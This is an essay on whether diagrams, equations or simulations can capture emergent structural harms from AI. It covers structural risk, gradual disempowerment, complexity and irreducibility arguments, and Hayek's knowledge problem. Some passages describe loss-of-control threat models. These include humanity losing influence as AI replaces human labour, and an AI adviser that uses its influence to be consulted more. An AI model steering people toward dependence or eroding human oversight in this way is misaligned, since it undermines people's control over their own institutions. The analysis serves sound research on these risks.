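# Whether emergent structural harms from AI can be captured by any model

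## What are emergent structural harms, and what would it take for a model to capture them?

Structural harm from artificial intelligence (AI) arises from how the technology changes incentives, institutions and relations between actors, rather than from a single malfunction or act of misuse. It is emergent when it results from the interaction of many parts and could not be found by examining any one of them alone. A company that replaces its clerks with software and a ministry that drafts its rules with a chatbot may each act sensibly, yet many such choices together may leave people with less say over how their society runs. Researchers disagree about whether a model, meaning a diagram, a set of equations or a computer simulation, can capture such harm. Much of the disagreement is about the word "capture", which can refer to at least five different achievements.

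### Structure beside accident and misuse

In 2019 most analysts sorted the dangers of AI into misuse, where a person uses the technology for harmful purposes, and accidents, where a system behaves in ways its makers did not intend. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that both categories focus attention on the last step in a causal chain. Their example is the railway system of 1914. On one prominent reading, which historians still debate, interlocking timetables forced European states to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped widen the war even though nobody misused the trains and they ran as designed.

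Zwetsloot and Dafoe distinguish structural harms from accidents and misuse by asking what would have happened if one agent had behaved differently. A more careful engineer might prevent an accident, and stopping a criminal prevents the misuse. When the cause is structural, changing one agent's behavior leaves the risk roughly the same. They compare structural harm to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than which event set it off.

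AI and structure influence each other. AI can change structure even if no AI system takes part in the fighting. For example, if better data processing let one state track another's hidden missiles, both would have reason to escalate early in a crisis. Structure can also change what people do with AI. When an Uber self-driving car killed a person in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system, but investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than its competitors, at a time when their unit faced possible cuts.

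Google DeepMind has since used the same test to define "structural risks". *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses the term only for harms that arise from the interaction of several people, organisations or AI systems, where changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment (the fit between its goals and human intentions) or one system's safety controls would not have prevented the harm. Google DeepMind's own strategy concentrates on misuse and misalignment. The company argues that structural risks often call for new norms or institutions, which a developer is badly placed to supply.

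Accidents and structural harms can overlap. The Uber crash was an accident, but it also had structural causes. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, by Sam Clarke and Jess Whittlestone, therefore treats structure as a perspective on risk rather than a closed list of dangers. This is a problem for modellers, because there is no agreed list of what a model should include.

Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, builds on that perspective and sorts structural risks by where the causal chain starts. It may start in existing social conditions ("antecedent structural causes"), such as the norm of open release among software developers, which gives hostile states a powerful model at the same time as everyone else. It may also start in the technology ("antecedent AI system causes"), as when recommendation algorithms gradually shift what their users prefer and believe. In the third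 category, "deleterious feedback loops", the chain circles back on itself and has no useful starting point. For example, firms that fear falling behind cut corners on safety, governments that fear rival states invest more, and the money gives the firms more reason to hurry. This is a reinforcing loop because it amplifies a change, whereas a balancing loop counteracts one. Kilian admits that the scheme has a chicken-and-egg problem, since each kind of cause sets off the others.

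### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes one such harm in detail, arguing that humanity could lose control of its own civilisation without any AI system seizing power. In the paper's account, economies, cultures and states now serve human interests tolerably well both because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because they depend on human labour and thought. A system that needs people has to keep them alive, educated and reasonably cooperative. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it. As AI replaces people at work, the dependence fades, and so does much of the deliberate steering.

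In the economy, pay for labour makes up about 60% of US output and consumer spending about 70%, so households earn money by working and direct production by spending it. As firms that insist on close human oversight lose ground to firms that delegate to AI, labour's share shrinks and production responds less to what households want. A feedback loop starts even before automation does, because people who expect it invest less in their own skills, which makes automation more attractive.

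In culture, a destructive ideology could do only limited damage before it destroyed its own base, because it needed living human followers. That limit weakens once AI systems write, select and pass on much of what circulates. States have also needed people, as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues point to countries funded by oil revenue that answer less to their citizens, and they expect a state funded by taxes on AI profits to gradually become less accountable too.

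The argument depends most on the links between the economy, the state and culture. Kulveit and colleagues list six, one in each direction between each pair. Companies that profit from replacing staff with AI can spend those profits on lobbying (economy to state) and on media and advertising (economy to culture). Looser rules and a public more favorable to AI then speed up the replacement (state to economy, culture to economy), and profits grow again.

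Kulveit and colleagues argue against relying on voters or regulators to act as balancing loops that pull the firms back, because the links between systems transmit influence whether or not it serves people, and a remedy in one system can move the problem into another. For example, if a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income, household spending recovers. But the state now funds its citizens instead of depending on them for revenue, so it loses one of its old reasons to heed the public.

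*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes a related possibility called accumulative risk. Most writing on AI catastrophe imagines a single decisive event. On the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions such as manipulation, insecurity and lost trust weaken society's resilience over years, much as minor greenhouse gas emissions add up, until a triggering event causes a collapse from which society cannot recover. Disempowerment as Kulveit and colleagues describe it requires neither a trigger nor a collapse, and output could grow quickly throughout, so a model built to detect crashes would miss it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises both scenarios and points out that accounts of this kind assume, openly or tacitly, that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose power.

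### Why such harm is hard to observe

A modeller would normally check a model of this sort against cases, but the cases are hard to see. Smuha (2021), in *Beyond the individual*, explains why from a legal standpoint. If the police use a biased face-recognition system, each person they wrongly stop suffers individual harm, and the sum of these harms is collective harm. The practice also causes societal harm, because it damages the interest that everyone, including people who never pass the camera, has in living in a society that treats its members equally.

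Harm of this last kind tends to appear late, long after the systems came into use, and the delay obscures what caused it. It usually comes from widespread repetition, so that no single use looks harmful. Many hands contribute: the makers of a system's components, the staff of the organisation that runs it, and a whole network of organisations that run similar systems. Smuha compares all this with pollution, but an oil spill is visible and measurable in a way that a weakened rule of law is not. Nor do individuals sound the alarm. They may not know that a system has harmed them, and if they do know, the loss is often too small to justify the cost of a complaint. (Smuha calls this the "threshold problem".)

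The other kind of threshold, the point beyond which a society cannot recover, is no clearer. Kasirzadeh leaves locating it to future work, and Kulveit and colleagues list it as an open research question. They also note that there is no outside reference point for judging how well an economy or a culture serves people. The measures they propose, such as AI's share of national output or the complexity of legislation, are indirect.

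Other work describes the harms similarly. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 86 papers and concluded that such risks rarely have a single source and tend to build up gradually. The review documents how scholars describe the risks without judging whether they are right, so it is evidence that scholars agree, not that the harms exist. *Collective Societal Risks*, an analysis by the Swedish National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), argues that EU rules depend on identifying an incident and a clear cause, while many effects of AI on behaviour and markets are lawful, gradual and diffuse.

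*Who's in Charge?* (2026) provides small-scale evidence by examining real chatbot conversations for signs that users end up with distorted beliefs or with value judgments that are not their own. It treats gradual disempowerment as a more permanent and structural condition. It suggests that these individual effects might lead to gradual disempowerment because teams of people and AI whose work departs from human values could still outcompete teams without AI. This step from individual conversations to society depends on an argument about competition, which a model could make explicit.

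### Four kinds of model

A causal map, also called a causal loop diagram, uses arrows between variables to show which ones raise or lower others, but not by how much. For example, reliance on AI reduces practice, less practice reduces skill, and reduced skill increases reliance. Kilian draws such a map, in which race dynamics raise the chance of conflict and disinformation lowers trust. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (Pilditch, 2024) describes a more densely connected set of causes and effects around officials and managers who ask AI for help with hard decisions. They want help because the problem is obscure, but for the same reason they can miss errors in the help they get. Undetected errors leave trust too high, high trust weakens oversight, and weak oversight permits more use.

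System dynamics adds numerical simulation, with equations for quantities that accumulate (stocks) and the rates that change them (flows). In the same example, skill is a stock that practice increases and disuse reduces, and the computer calculates month by month how far it falls as people hand over more of their work.

Two recent papers use related equations for reliance. *Human-AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse* (2026) links human thinking, the stock of data and the quality of AI models through one variable, *u*, which runs from 0 to 1 and stands for how much thinking people offload. Above a critical value of *u* the system passes from mutual improvement into decline. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) follows one person and one AI adviser. At each step the person's behaviour is a mixture,

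(1 − ε) × (what the person would have done anyway) + ε × (what the adviser directs),

where ε is the probability of following the advice. Use raises ε and disuse lowers it, so an adviser that spends its present influence on being consulted has more influence later.

An agent-based model simulates many individuals who each follow rules, and the overall pattern results from their interaction. For example, a modeller might have each of a thousand simulated office workers copy whichever colleague finishes first, then check whether anyone still works unaided at the end. When language models play the individuals, the model is called a generative social simulation.

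In an equilibrium model, each actor chooses the best response to what the others do, and the modeller works out the joint result. For example, each firm might decide how much to delegate to AI given its rivals' decisions, and all of them end up delegating more than any would like. This closely fits the definition of structural harm, because the bad result would persist even if any single firm changed its mind. However, the model relies on a strong assumption about how well the actors calculate.

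### Five senses of "capture"

| Sense | What the model has to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Complete representation | Include everything that affects the outcome | Every firm, voter and AI system in a country, with all their dealings |
| Prediction of particular outcomes | State what will happen, where and when | Labour's share of income in one country falls below 40% in a given year |
| Prediction of patterns | State the shape of events without dates or places | Wages rise as automation spreads, then fall sharply |
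| Demonstration of a mechanism | Show that certain assumptions are enough to produce the harm | Firms that each delegate sensibly together lose control that all of them wanted to keep |
| Ranking of policies | Show which measure does better than another | A tax on AI profits preserves more human influence than compulsory human sign-off |

A model can achieve one of these without achieving the next. A mechanism demonstrated in a model may never operate in the world. A ranking of policies can be valid without a forecast if one policy does better under every assumption that anyone takes seriously.

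Sceptics argue that no model can represent a society completely, and hardly anyone disagrees. Even Kasirzadeh, who recommends systems analysis, calls a full map of society's subsystems and their relations infeasible. Sceptics also argue that models can't predict particular outcomes. Some appeal to complexity, some to reflexivity (people learn of a forecast and change the behaviour it describes), and some to the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that the necessary facts are scattered among millions of people. Modellers concede much of this too. Kasirzadeh uses curves comparing sudden and accumulating catastrophe to illustrate qualitative differences, not to predict timing or exact severity. Kilian calls the interactions behind structural risk inherently unpredictable but still proposes simulating them to prepare for surprises, which doesn't require forecasting particular events.

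Defenders say models can capture these harms in the other three senses. *Human-AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse* predicts testable patterns, including less varied human writing as dependence on AI grows and a sharp change once dependence passes a critical point. So far its support is a simulation of its own equations, which shows that the equations behave as described but doesn't test whether societies behave the same way.

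*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* aims to capture a mechanism and describes its central equation as a deliberate caricature. The equation omits people who hear the advice and form a different plan, like a driver who infers from a suggested turn that there is traffic ahead and takes a third road. A sceptic can fairly ask how much of the result would hold if such people were included. More generally, a reinforcing loop in a model's output is unsurprising when the modeller has written one into the assumptions.

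The disagreement matters most in practice for policy. Kasirzadeh values systems analysis partly as a way to find when and how to intervene. Sceptics doubt that it can do this under deep uncertainty, when the parties cannot agree on the right model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes. Some add that officials use models to lend authority to decisions they made for other reasons. In the case of the tax on AI companies, a causal map can show that the payments restore household spending and also make citizens dependent on the state. The map has no quantities, so it cannot show which effect is larger, and the ranking depends on that.

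## Does complexity itself put society beyond modelling?

Some sceptics hold that society is too complex to model, however much data and computing power the modeller has. Three arguments support that view. The philosopher Paul Cilliers argued that nothing smaller than a complex system can fully represent it. The philosopher Mark Bedau and the physicist Stephen Wolfram pointed out that some outcomes can only be worked out by running every step. The biologist Stuart Kauffman and several co-authors claim that nobody can even list in advance what a living or social system might do. All three arguments count against complete representation. They are much weaker against models of patterns or mechanisms, although Kauffman's threatens some of those too.

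### Complexity that no model can compress

Cilliers (2002), in *Why We Cannot Know Complex Things Completely*, argued that the study of complexity explains why human knowledge has limits and offers no way around them. The premises appear more fully in an earlier article, in which Cilliers applied complexity theory to companies and other organisations. Put together, they run as follows:

1. A complex system behaves as it does because of relations among its parts, and these relations extend over the whole system.
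2. The relations are nonlinear, meaning that effects are out of proportion to causes and do not simply add up. No smaller set of relations can therefore represent them. (Cilliers's phrase is that complexity "is not compressible".)
3. The system is open to its surroundings, so nobody can say exactly where it ends.
4. Any usable model is smaller than the system and leaves something out.
5. Under nonlinear conditions, a factor that looked insignificant may turn out to matter, and the modeller cannot know this beforehand.

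Therefore, no model can give complete knowledge of a complex system or predict its behaviour exactly. For example, a model of how law firms adopt AI might leave out professional insurance because premiums have barely changed for years. If insurers then refuse to cover contracts that no AI has checked, adoption may jump for a reason the model omits.

Cilliers nonetheless wrote that complex systems have robust structure, that models supply vital information, and that scientists and managers should do all the calculation they can. He thought calculation was never enough, because somebody has to choose what goes into the model and interpret what comes out. He also remarked that most models of complex systems show general kinds of behaviour rather than reproduce a particular system, which is close to demonstrating a mechanism.

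The argument would rule out predicting patterns as well only if anything omitted from a model made the rest of it unreliable. Gases are a counterexample. An office room holds far more than 10²⁵ air molecules, and according to *Prediction* (2010) the path of each becomes unpredictable after a few collisions. Yet *Mastering Uncertainty* (2025) points out that the gas as a whole obeys pV = nRT, which predicts the pressure from the volume, temperature and amount of gas, using almost no information about the individual molecules.

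A defender of Cilliers could reply that a gas isn't complex in the relevant sense. But if "complex" means "having no adequate simpler description", then calling society complex assumes the conclusion. Whether some aspect of society has a simpler description is a question for research. The philosopher Lee McIntyre made a similar point in 1998, arguing that a system that is complex under one description may be simple under another, and that scientists look for the simpler description. Cilliers found this useful in general, but objected that it separates the world too sharply from our descriptions of it and invites relativism. His objection concerns what makes a description true, and leaves open whether a simpler one exists.

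Cilliers held that neural networks, webs of simple units that learn by adjusting the strength of their connections, model complex systems better than explicit rules do. Van der Merwe (2021), in *On Paul Cilliers' Approach to Complexity*, argues that this preference conflicts with the rest of Cilliers' theory, which holds that every model depends on its context and that none has a privileged claim to be right. A neural network is also far simpler than a brain or a language, so if rule-based models are discredited because they compress what they model, neural networks are too.

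Van der Merwe considers three replies Cilliers might make and objects to each. Cilliers could say that networks are the best models only by present standards, but then physics would be better than astrology only by present convention. He could use networks for problems that clever technique can solve and keep his philosophy for the rest, but that philosophy rules out such sharp divisions. Or he could accept the contradiction, but then he would have no standard for calling a claim wrong.

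The answer about astrology is too hasty, because a model can be provisional and still pass tests that astrology fails. But the same point helps modellers, because if some simplifications do better than others at a given task, leaving things out does not by itself discredit a model. Woermann, Human and Preiser, who follow Cilliers, accept this in *General complexity*. They call the best available models "useful, but provisional" and say that "pockets of stability" make modelling possible.

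### Outcomes that only a full run can reveal

Bedau (1997), in *Weak Emergence*, calls a large-scale state of a system weakly emergent if one can derive it from the rules for the parts and the outside conditions, but only by simulation. One of his examples comes from the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are alive or dead. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell survives only if two or three are. One starting pattern of five cells, the R pentomino, throws off debris and small travelling shapes. As far as anyone knew, the only way to find out whether it grows for ever was to run the game. Bedau adds that even the all-knowing calculator that Laplace imagined would have to simulate, though faster.

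Wolfram calls a closely related obstacle computational irreducibility. A process is irreducible if no method of finding its state after a million steps is much quicker than working through them all. Wolfram suggested that such processes are common in nature and explain why scientists struggle with complex systems. If they are common in society too, no equation can provide a shortcut to their outcomes.

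This argument is against shortcuts, not simulation. Bedau's definition guarantees that a simulation would give the answer. Irreducibility also concerns the number of steps, not the time they take, so a fast computer could still finish before a slow system does. The difficulty for a social modeller is getting the inputs. A player of the Game of Life knows the exact rule and starting position, but nobody knows either for a country. Obtaining them would mean representing the country completely, which Cilliers had already ruled out.

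Bedau's account allows for less demanding aims. He extends the definition to laws and patterns that appear only after simulations from many starting conditions, and he admits that a detailed simulation can hide a simpler large-scale explanation. Philosophers disagree about whether the need to simulate is a feature of the world or only of our knowledge of it. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* defends the first view, but the modeller has to run the simulation either way.

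### Simple patterns in irreducible systems

*On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (Israeli and Goldenfeld, 2004) examines how often a simpler large-scale description exists, using the elementary cellular automata that Wolfram had made famous. Each automaton is a row of cells that hold 0 or 1. At every step, a cell takes a new value that depends on its own value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can hold eight combinations of values, and a rule assigns 0 or 1 to each combination, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules.

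Israeli and Goldenfeld tried to "coarse-grain" each rule by replacing it with a rule for larger blocks. They grouped the cells into blocks of N, chose a way to translate each block into a single coarse cell, and searched for a rule for updating the coarse cells. For any starting row, running the original rule for N steps and then translating had to give exactly the same result as translating first and then running the coarse rule for one step.

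Rule 146 is a good example because its output looks random. If each group of three cells is treated as one coarse cell, which is 1 only if all three are 1, the coarse cells follow rule 128. Under that rule, a cell stays 1 only if both its neighbours are also 1, and a 0 never becomes 1, so stretches of 1s shrink from their edges at a constant rate. The large solid blocks are easy to predict, even though the fine detail is as complex as before.

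Israeli and Goldenfeld coarse-grained 240 of the 256 rules. They failed with the other 16, which are rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their mirror images and 0–1 reversals, and could not tell whether the cause was limited computing power or something deeper. In *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, Song and Grochow (2020) used a faster search that covered every block size up to seven. They found 56 further links between rules but could not coarse-grain any of the same 16.

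The count of 240 overstates the result. Rule 110 was the only elementary rule that Israeli and Goldenfeld knew to be provably irreducible, since it can carry out any computation. Its simplest coarse version tracks only whether the block 01010 appears, and rule 110 never produces that block, so the prediction is correct but almost useless. Rule 146 yields a more interesting pattern, but nobody had proved that rule irreducible.

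Israeli and Goldenfeld's later paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2006), offers a better case. It studied a 14-state automaton that can imitate any other. When the unspecified parts of its rule are filled in suitably, this automaton has a coarse version that correctly tracks three kinds of lasting structure and ignores the rest. Experiments on thousands of random rules also led Israeli and Goldenfeld to conjecture that almost every automaton has a coarse description at a large enough scale, though they could not prove it.

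The same paper includes Rule 184, a simple model of one-lane traffic in which 1 is a car, 0 is an empty stretch, and a car moves forward if the space ahead is free. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the road into pairs of cells and recorded only how many cars each pair held, which gave a three-state model of empty road, flowing traffic and jams. Jams are a collective outcome that no driver intends, and this model follows them without tracking individual cars.

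These findings also bear on Cilliers's fifth premise, that an omitted detail may turn out to matter. In rule 146, swapping one small block for another can change the fine pattern without limit in space or time, but the coarse pattern does not change if the coarse description treats the two blocks as identical. An omitted detail can therefore have large effects on the system without changing the answer to the modeller's question. Israeli and Goldenfeld could confirm this because they knew the full rule and could check every case. Nobody can do that for a society, so a social modeller has to find out from experience whether an omission is harmless.

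Some writers draw broader conclusions from the cellular automata than the evidence supports. *Interdisciplinarity in Socio-economics, mathematical analysis and predictability of complex systems* (2008) infers that a predictive theory may depend simply on finding the right level of description. *Mastering Uncertainty* attributes irreducibility to our failure to identify the relevant variables. But Israeli and Goldenfeld limited their claim to systems whose complexity comes from very simple rules, and 16 of the simplest rules have no known coarse description.

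Calling a harm "emergent" doesn't settle whether it can be modelled either. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) counts something as emergent only if it has a compressed description that still predicts its behaviour, so by that definition every emergent harm has a simpler model. *What Emergence Can Possibly Mean* (2024) includes both cases where a short formula connects the small scale to the large and cases where the connection can't be stated briefly. Gradual disempowerment could be of either kind.

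### An unpredictable path with a steady pattern

A single equation can show how a system's path can be unpredictable even when its overall pattern is predictable. The rule replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1 − x), and repeats. Starting from 0.3, the rounded values are 0.84, 0.54, 0.99 and 0.02. The rule involves no chance, but a small error in the starting value doubles on average at every step. After 20 steps it has grown by a factor of 2²⁰, or about a million, so an initial error of one millionth is as wide as the whole range and the forecast is worthless. Measuring the starting value a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only ten steps.

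The long-run pattern can still be calculated. If we write x as sin²(πy/2), where y also runs from 0 to 1, the rule is to double y if it is below ½ and otherwise replace it with 2 − 2y. Each step stretches the range to twice its length and folds it back on itself. The stretching doubles the errors, but stretching and folding together keep an even spread of points even, and from almost any starting point y spends equal time in intervals of equal length. x is below 0.25 exactly when sin(πy/2) is below ½, which happens when y is below ⅓. So in the long run x spends exactly one third of its time below 0.25.

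A forecaster who cannot predict x at step 50 can therefore still say with confidence that about a third of the next million values will be below 0.25. Hayek called this kind of forecast a pattern prediction, and chaos alone does not prevent it.

### When the rules change as well

The figure of one third depends on the number 4 in the rule. If the 4 is replaced with 3.2, x soon settles into alternating between about 0.51 and 0.80, so the share of time below 0.25 falls from a third to zero. A forecaster who had watched a million steps under the old rule would have measured the old share almost perfectly but would be wrong to expect it after the change, and more data from the old rule would not have helped.

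Society may be in this position. People change how they interact by passing laws, inventing products and learning from one another, whereas molecules always collide in the same way. *Beyond networks, towards adaptive systems* (2024) lists conditions under which coarse-graining can fail, including changing environments, systems far from equilibrium, and interactions that cross from one scale to another. Most societies meet all of these conditions. For example, a new technique in one company can alter a whole labour market, which then alters what companies try next.

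Gradual disempowerment is a particularly hard case because the feared harm is itself a change of rules. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and states have served people partly because they depended on people. All existing records of how wages, taxes and votes affect one another come from societies with that dependence. If AI removes it, statistics from those records may no longer apply, just as the one-third share stopped holding after the change from 4 to 3.2. A lasting loss of human control would also happen only once, so there would be no long run of repetitions to average over, as there was for the share below 0.25.

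A changing rule still leaves something to model. If r is the number in the rule, a mathematician can work out the pattern for each value of r. For example, x settles at a single value when r is between 1 and 3 and alternates between two values when r is slightly above 3. Social modellers could likewise work out what would happen if the economy's dependence on human labour fell below a certain point, without forecasting whether or when it will. This assumes they know which quantity will change and what the alternatives are, which Kauffman disputes.

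### Possibilities that nobody can list

In the equation, x can never be anything but a number between 0 and 1. Longo, Montévil and Kauffman (2012), in *No entailing laws, but enablement in the evolution of the biosphere*, argue that living things have no such fixed range. The argument goes like this:

1. To calculate how a system will develop, one needs its laws of motion, the full set of states it could be in, and its boundary conditions (the fixed surroundings in which the laws operate).
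2. Evolution keeps producing new functions and new niches, and these change both the possible states and the boundary conditions.
3. Nobody can state the new functions and niches in advance.
4. So nobody can deduce the course of evolution from laws.

Kauffman, in *The end of a physics worldview*, compares this with billiards. A physicist who knows the laws of motion still cannot work out where the balls will go without knowing where the table's edges are. Kauffman and Roli (2021), in *The world is not a theorem*, make a mathematical version of the claim about affordances, the opportunities an organism can use to reach its goals. They argue that set theory does not apply to affordances, and that there can therefore be no mathematical theory of how the biosphere evolves.

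Kauffman extends the argument to economies, legal systems and cultures, where it has some intuitive appeal. An economist who tried in 1980 to list every occupation of 2020 would not have thought of the search-engine consultant, because search engines did not yet exist. A list of the ways AI could weaken people's influence over their governments would probably have similar gaps.

One reply is that a large-scale quantity can stay well defined while its components change. Labour's share of income lies between 0 and 100% whatever jobs exist, so a model of that share does not need a list of future occupations. The reply works as long as the quantity keeps its meaning. If most households came to live on dividends from AI companies, labour's share could fall to almost nothing, and the fall would not show how much influence people still had.

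Another reply is that models can work over short periods, when the list of possibilities hardly changes. Epidemiologists can model how an infection will spread through a city over the next few weeks, although nobody can list everything the virus might evolve into. The reply is weaker for harms that build up over decades, especially if AI speeds up the arrival of new products and institutions.

Demonstrating a mechanism is safer still, because an unforeseen invention may make the model's assumptions irrelevant to the world but cannot make the demonstration invalid. Rankings of policies are much more vulnerable, since a policy may do best in every scenario the analysts wrote down and still fail in one nobody thought of. Kauffman's argument therefore weakens the claim that a policy is robust, but policymakers still have reason to prefer a policy that does well in a hundred known scenarios to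 one that does well in three.

### Complexity in AI governance

In the white paper *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, Paz (2025) draws on complexity to criticise laws that sort AI systems into risk classes and impose stricter duties on the higher ones, because they are based on the assumption that causes lead to effects in a stable and roughly proportional way. In practice, companies adapt to the law and the harm moves elsewhere.

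Paz illustrates this with an invented case. A regulator classifies AI hiring systems as high-risk and requires bias audits. Companies respond by splitting the decision among a filter, a recommendation system and a human reviewer, each below the legal threshold. Every part meets its formal requirements, but applicants still suffer discrimination because of how the parts interact. Smaller firms that cannot afford such arrangements leave the market, which becomes more concentrated. The harm is structural in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's sense, because no single company's decision produces it.

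Paz argues that finer risk categories and better data would not solve the problem, because risk is not a fixed property of an AI system. Paz still recommends more modelling, and wants regulators to map the actors and feedback loops, state their causal assumptions in formal models, and test rules in agent-based and system dynamics simulations before adopting them. Paz says that the mapping "does not seek exhaustive prediction" and that the simulations are valuable for revealing unintended consequences. The paper cites Cilliers for the view that uncertainty is a structural feature of complex systems. Paz and Cilliers both deny that complete foresight is possible but still see a use for models. Kilian takes much the same position on structural risk.

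Paz presents no working model, and the hiring case shows only that displacement of this kind is plausible. Paz also claims more for models than the proposal's modest language suggests. Paz wants system maps to find "leverage points", places where a small intervention has a disproportionately large effect. Choosing among these points means ranking policies, so a regulator has to know the direction of each effect as well as its potential size. In a nonlinear system, a small intervention in the wrong place can do disproportionate damage, and a map that omits one connection may show a harmful intervention as helpful.

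## Can anyone gather the knowledge such a model would need?

A regulator who wants to know whether a rule will reduce or increase a harm needs a map of how people and firms affect one another, as well as facts about them. Hayek (1945) argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that no central body can collect enough of these facts. Economists call this the knowledge problem. It is a strong reason to doubt predictions of particular outcomes, but Hayek thought predicting patterns was still possible, and some economists now think AI could solve part of the problem.

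### Facts that are scattered, unspoken or not yet in existence

Hayek argued that finding the best plan for an economy would be a matter of logic if a central planner had all the facts about resources, techniques and people's wants, but that no one mind ever has them. He makes three separate claims about why, and some are harder for a modeller to overcome than others.

The knowledge is dispersed among many people. A shipper earns a living by knowing which steamers are about to sail half empty, and an estate agent by knowing which properties are free this week. A planning office can't get such knowledge from statistics, because statisticians have to group items that differ in place and quality, and those differences may decide what someone should do. People in a market can instead respond to prices. If a source of tin disappears, the price rises and users economise, though hardly any of them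 know why.

People also have tacit knowledge, which they cannot put into words. Hayek pointed out that people constantly use rules and habits whose meaning they do not understand. An experienced receptionist may be able to tell which caller is really in trouble without being able to explain to a planner how.

Other facts exist only because people act in markets. Hayek said in his Nobel lecture, *The Pretence of Knowledge* (1974), that economists never know which wages would balance supply and demand for labour in every trade. Those wages would emerge from bargaining. Better surveys can gather dispersed facts, and close observation of people at work can reveal some tacit ones, but neither can record a price before bargaining has produced it.

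The 1945 essay also gives a reason to distrust steady statistics. Hayek argued that economic totals move much less than the details beneath them because people make deliberate adjustments every day, as when one supplier steps in after another fails to deliver, and not because random changes cancel out. A hospital might likewise report a constant error rate for years because experienced doctors keep catching its diagnostic software's mistakes, and nobody could tell from that rate that those doctors were about to retire.

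### Why patterns remain predictable

In his Nobel lecture, Hayek used Warren Weaver's distinction between unorganised and organised complexity. In a gas, which is unorganised, averages can stand in for facts about single molecules. In an organised system such as a market, the outcome also depends on how the individuals are connected, so averages are not enough to predict particular events. A forecaster without the individual facts can still predict general features of the outcome.

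His example is a ball game between players of similar ability. To predict the result, a spectator would need to know the state of each player's attention, heart and muscles at every moment. Without knowing any of this, a spectator who knows the rules of various games can soon tell which one the players are playing and what moves to expect.

Hayek's 1964 essay *The Theory of Complex Phenomena* uses Darwin's theory of evolution to show that pattern predictions have empirical content. Nobody can use the theory to predict which species will evolve next, but biologists would have to abandon it if horses began to bear winged foals. Hayek defended the use of mathematics in economics on similar grounds, arguing that equations can describe the general character of a market even when nobody knows the numbers that belong in them. He thought economists went wrong when they tried to find all those numbers.

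*Lesser Degrees of Explanation* points out that Hayek's method implies a "theory problem" as well as a data problem. A model may be so incompletely specified that even complete data would not yield a full explanation. For example, perfect records of who used which AI system would not show how much that use had weakened anyone's judgement unless the modeller also had a sound theory of how reliance affects judgement.

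Hayek also warned that social scientists tend to treat whatever they can measure as important, whereas physicists can usually measure the things that matter in their theories. In his example, economists advised governments to reduce unemployment by spending more because they had good figures linking total spending to total employment. Hayek blamed unemployment on a mismatch between the goods people wanted to buy and the trades in which people worked, but nobody could measure how far wages and prices were from the levels that would correct it. A false theory could therefore have better "scientific" evidence behind it than a true one.

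Hayek's warning is more convincing than his use of it. He conceded that economists could not test his own explanation statistically, and he based it on everyday experience and reasoning about how markets work. Showing that a rival theory relies on convenient data does not prove that the unmeasured cause is the right one. Someone who studies AI harms could make either mistake, by counting chatbot users because the data are available or by blaming a loss of autonomy that no evidence could disprove.

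### From central planning to AI harms

The 1945 essay was aimed at central planners. By 1974 Hayek was also attacking governments that managed total spending, and he complained about the publicity for *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report that used a computer simulation of the world economy. But he cited other economists' criticisms of that report and did not show how the knowledge problem applied to it. Extending the argument to models of AI harm takes some further steps:

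1. How much AI harms skill, trust or bargaining power depends on how many people and organisations respond to it in their own circumstances.
2. Facts about those circumstances are dispersed and partly tacit, and some do not exist until people act.
3. A modeller sees the circumstances mainly through statistics, which leave out local differences.
4. Some of these differences affect how large the harm is, or whether it happens at all.
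5. So a modeller cannot reliably say how large the harm will be in a particular place at a particular time.

To model how AI erodes accountants' skills, for example, a researcher would need to know how well accountants work without AI, which tasks they still practise, and how often they correct the software. The software's maker may have records of which suggestions accountants accepted, but those records don't show whether they checked the suggestions first. Supervisors may know who checks. The accountants may not find out how far their skills have declined until the software fails.

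Trust involves more tacit knowledge. Patients may follow an AI system's advice because they believe it, because they cannot get an appointment with a doctor, or because their doctor seems to approve. Surveys record how much patients say they trust the system, and usage data record what they did. A model of trust also needs information about what patients would do after a serious error, but many could not say because they have never had to decide.

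Bargaining power depends on what each side would do if talks broke down. An employer has a private estimate of what it would cost to replace staff with AI, and the staff know what other jobs they could get. Each has reasons to mislead the other, and therefore any researcher whose findings the other might read. The terms they would settle on do not exist until they negotiate.

The argument is weakest where it moves from planning to modelling. A planner has to issue exact instructions, such as how much tin each factory will receive, and one missing local fact can make an instruction wrong. Someone modelling a risk may only need to know, for example, whether accountants lose skill faster than firms notice, and a sample of a few hundred firms might settle that. Someone demonstrating a mechanism can stipulate the local facts instead of gathering them.

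Ranking policies falls somewhere in between. Suppose a trial in fifty firms shows that accountants keep more of their skill by doing one audit a month unaided than by attending a training course. A regulator could act on that without knowing much about any one firm. But if the ranking differs in small firms, the regulator needs the local facts.

### Whether AI can gather what planners could not

The dispute over AI revives an older one about central planning. In 1920 the economist Ludwig von Mises argued that socialist planners could not calculate efficiently without market prices. Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner replied in the 1930s that a planning board could set prices itself, and Hayek wrote his essay to answer them. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI weakens Hayek's answer by turning local knowledge into something a headquarters can copy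 and by increasing how much information a headquarters can process.

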